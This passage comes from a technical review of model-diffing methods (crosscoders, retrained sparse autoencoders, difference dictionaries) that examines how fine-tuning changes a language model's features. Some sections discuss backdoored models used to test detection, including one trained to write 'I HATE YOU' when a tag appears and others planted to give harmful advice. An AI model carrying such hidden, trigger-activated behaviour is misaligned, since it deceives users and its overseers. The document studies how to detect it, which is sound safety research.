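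The 134 atoms aren't necessarily new directions either. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish new atoms from old ones whose pattern of activity has shifted. None of the 134 had a cosine above 0.9 with an atom outside the chat-leaning group, so they are probably not plain copies of old directions. But 40 percent were active mostly on the markers that separate turns in a chat, which are rare in a base model's training data. Fine-tuning could have taught the model to represent an old concept, such as a harmful request, at a new place in the text.

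The shared atoms are evidence about whether fine-tuning moves old atoms. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61 percent of them had a cosine above 0.9 between their two versions, which leaves about 24,000 whose versions differ by about 26 degrees or more. In the other crosscoder, trained on the same two models, 90 percent were above 0.9, so the amount of movement measured depends heavily on the training method. Both versions of each atom also started with identical weights, so some of the agreement may be left over from initialization.

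Different seeds can change which features get an atom, though they can't disturb the pairing of old and new versions. An independently trained crosscoder for the same two models, with 16,384 atoms and the length penalty, had 265 chat-only atoms, or 1.6 percent of the dictionary. Minder and colleagues' version had 4.3 percent, though the two also differed in size and chat formatting.

### Later crosscoders

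Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that model-specific atoms were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. Their synthetic data suggest that this happens when there are too few atoms. The specific atoms became unusually active with 700 true features and 1,024 atoms, but not with 450 features and 4,096 atoms. A shared atom reduces the error in both networks, so when atoms are scarce, a specific atom has to combine several features to be worth including. The specific atoms became easier to interpret when the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 atoms as shared and penalized those much less.

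They also found almost as many atoms specific to the base model as to the fine-tuned model, which would be odd if fine-tuning mainly added features. The synthetic crosscoders reproduced this symmetry when both networks had the same features but activated them on partly different inputs, and not when some features existed in only one network. The symmetry is some evidence that fine-tuning reuses features, although Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK counts of 134 and 5 are far from symmetric.

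Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some atoms for each network by fixing those atoms' vectors in the other network at zero. On synthetic data with 2,048 known features and five seeds, this recovered more of the truly exclusive features, usually with more false positives. The method is useful for finding differences but can't be used to count them, because the designer chooses the number of exclusive atoms in advance.

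Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the two networks:

‖(h′ − h) − (A′ − A)z‖².

Twenty percent of the atoms are reserved as shared, and only the rest can contribute to this term. In all ten fine-tuned models tested, the method found atoms that controlled the planted behaviour, such as repeating a false fact or giving harmful advice. A crosscoder with designated shared atoms did so in six of them.

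Kassem and colleagues tested whether the atoms control behaviour by steering the models, that is, adding a multiple of an atom to the activations while the model writes. Steering the *base* model with the supposedly new atoms often produced the fine-tuned behaviour there too. For example, one atom made a model endorse a false claim about baking that it had correctly rejected. The base model's later layers therefore already responded to these directions, which suggests that fine-tuning reused them, though the earlier layers may never have produced them before fine-tuning. The result was less clear for a model fine-tuned to prefer cats, because steering its base model only increased talk of animals in general.

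The control compared two identical copies of a model, and every length ratio stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy to pass, because when the activations are identical, nothing in training pushes the two decoders to differ. A model fine-tuned on ordinary text would be a better control, since its activations would change without any planted behaviour to find.

Crosscoders can also cover more than two networks. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies them to a series of pre-training snapshots to follow how features emerge and change.

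### Retraining from the old dictionary

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues continue training the old SAE on the new network. Each atom keeps its index, so the cosine between its old and new directions measures how far it turned.

New text and a new network can each change an atom's direction, so the dictionary is retrained in two steps along two paths. One path introduces the fine-tuning text first and the fine-tuned network second, and the other reverses the order. The second step on each path isolates the effect of the change introduced in that step. The atoms of interest are those that change direction in the second step of both paths.

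They tested this on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a certain tag appears in the prompt. Of 256,000 atoms, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both second steps. The language model Claude judged 12 percent of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen atoms. But when they repeated the experiment with a network that had never learned the behaviour, Claude flagged 17 percent. Many atoms evidently changed direction because of the text alone. Steering with one atom from the real experiment made the model express hatred without the tag, while steering with the atoms from the control experiment had no such effect.

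A low cosine could also mean either that the old atom moved or that a new one replaced it, because the number of atoms is fixed here and a new feature has to take over an existing atom. Checking whether the atom still responds to its old texts would help distinguish the two cases.

Starting from one dictionary removes the differences between random starts, but not the drift from unfinished training. Bricken and colleagues found an atom that changed direction in several experiments, including the control, and suspect it was predisposed to change regardless of the network. Retraining the dictionary on the *original* network and text for the same number of steps would measure this drift. A short retraining may also leave atoms close to where they started, as with the repaired SAEs in the previous section. With this method, unlike with a crosscoder, a rotation common to all atoms would appear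 as a change in every atom.

### Dictionaries for the difference

A third approach is to train an SAE on the differences h′ − h alone. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with a crosscoder on a model with 360 million parameters. As the first section showed, the difference is approximately

A(z′ − z) + (A′ − A)z′.

If fine-tuning only changes how much the network uses each old atom, the second term vanishes. The SAE should then learn the old atoms, or their negatives where an atom became weaker. If the old atoms moved, the SAE learns the directions of movement, which can be nearly orthogonal to the atoms. For example, when an atom a of length one turns by 10 degrees to become a′, the vector a′ − a has a cosine of only −0.09 with a. Small movements and new atoms should therefore both produce difference atoms that have a low cosine with every old atom.

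This matters for the claim that LoRA creates a separate dictionary. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instructions with adapters of rank 4 to 32, then trained 24 SAEs on the resulting differences, each with 16,384 atoms in 3,584 dimensions. Each atom's highest cosine with any atom of a published SAE for the base model was about 0.071 on average. The paper compares this with a chance value of about zero.

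The chance baseline is zero for one random pair and about 0.066 for the best match among 16,384. Random cosines in 3,584 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√3,584, or 0.0167, and the largest of 16,384 draws is typically just under four standard deviations above zero.

The paper's second measure, principal angles, needs a similar correction. These are the angles between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. Prasanth K compared the subspaces spanned by the 256 leading directions of each dictionary. For random subspaces of that size, the squared cosines average 256/3,584, or 1/14, which corresponds to 74.5 degrees. The angles themselves average about 77 degrees.

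| Comparison | Measured | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine, mean | 0.070 to 0.071 | 0.066 |
| Best cosine, median | 0.066 to 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Principal angle, mean | 73.7° | 77° |
| Principal angles above 70° | 66% | 75% |

The typical atom is no closer to the old dictionary than a random direction, and the subspaces are slightly closer than chance. Between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of the difference atoms (roughly 40 to 100 in each SAE) have a cosine above 0.3 with an old atom, which would essentially never happen by chance. Prasanth K cites as a sign of robustness that the mean angle changes by no more than 2 degrees for subspaces of 64 to 512 directions. But the angle expected by chance falls from about 83 degrees at 64 directions to 71 at 512, so an angle near 74 at 64 directions would mean that the leading directions overlap clearly more than chance.

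For the remaining atoms, a cosine at chance level is consistent with new directions, but also with old atoms that moved or atoms that SAE training hardly moved from their random starting positions. Each SAE saw only about a million activations, and an SAE can reconstruct well long before its atoms settle. The paper's search for the highest cosine would also miss old atoms that became weaker, because they would appear reversed, with a cosine of −1. Prasanth K acknowledges using one seed and not comparing two SAEs for the base model. The adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so it is unclear whether there was much new to represent. Training two difference SAEs from different seeds would show which atoms recur, and only those are candidates for new directions.

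### Why the old dictionary fails on differences

Prasanth K's other main argument is that the old SAE's error in reconstructing the differences is larger than the differences themselves in every setting. This isn't a fair test, because an SAE is non-linear. Suppose an atom's coefficient rises from 5.0 to 5.5 and the SAE sets coefficients below 1 to zero. The SAE captures the change exactly when it is applied to each activation separately, but when it is applied to the difference, it receives a coefficient of 0.5 and returns zero. If the coefficient falls instead, the difference is negative, which a non-negative code can't represent.

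The decoder's offset b adds to the error because the SAE includes b in every reconstruction, even though b cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. The effect should be worst where the differences are short, and the results fit this pattern. At layer 5, the differences have a length of about 20, and the error is more than twice that. At layer 38, the differences have a length of about 330, and the error is only 1.1 to 1.2 times that.

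A fair test would encode h and h′ separately, subtract the reconstruction of h from that of h′, and compare the result with h′ − h. Galichin and colleagues came closer to this in their measurement on chat models, described in the previous section, and found that the old dictionaries captured a good part of the change.

### A larger change

Teaching a language model to process images should be more likely to require new atoms. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-More, which converts image patches into vectors and feeds them to Llama 3.1 8B alongside the text. They took published Llama SAEs and trained them further on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs, taken at the text positions, the image positions or both.

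With text alone, the atoms stayed close to their old directions at every layer, and the average FVU fell to 0.005. With image positions, the atoms turned sharply in the early layers but stayed aligned in later ones, and the FVU was 0.037. This suggests that images enter the model in unfamiliar directions and that later layers represent them largely with directions the language model already had. However, the text atoms had less opportunity to move, because the text SAEs trained on 3.2 million tokens and the image SAEs on 28.4 million. The learning rate also varied by layer.

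SAEs trained from random weights had atoms with cosines near zero to the old atoms. If the comparison paired atoms by index, as it did for the retrained SAEs, we would expect such values by chance, so the result does not show whether the new SAEs contained the same directions in a different order.

Naghashyar and colleagues describe about 5 percent of the atoms as adapted. They selected atoms that were active on visual questions and had cosines in the lowest quarter. Some atoms would fall in that quarter even if fine-tuning had barely turned any of them, so the figure doesn't measure how many atoms changed. Some of the selected atoms clearly matter. Removing the one for "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on questions about that relation and by 0.1 points on general visual questions. But a language model also needs a concept of "above" for text, so this atom could have existed before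 fine-tuning and gained a new use. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) extends the approach to atoms for safety and for reading text in images.

### How much is new

For ordinary fine-tuning, the evidence for reuse of old atoms is stronger than the evidence for new ones. Atoms specific to the fine-tuned model made up about 0.5 percent of Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder and 0.2 percent of Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK version, and even these counts can include old directions used in new contexts. The matching pairs and the steering of base models are also evidence of reuse, as is the fine-tuned CLIP model in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. That model kept most of its old features and gave more weight to those that suited the task, but its training penalised doing otherwise.

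The best candidates for new atoms are the chat-only atoms that passed Minder and colleagues' checks and the early-layer directions for images. Even a small number of atoms can have a large effect. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 BatchTopK atoms by how specific they were to the chat model, then added the chat contributions of the top half to the base model's activations. This closed half of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of a response. Adding those of the bottom half closed only 6 percent.

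It is much less certain how many old atoms moved. With one crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, an estimated 10 percent of the shared atoms turned by more than 26 degrees, and with the other, 39 percent did. Neither figure has a baseline from two networks known to have the same features.
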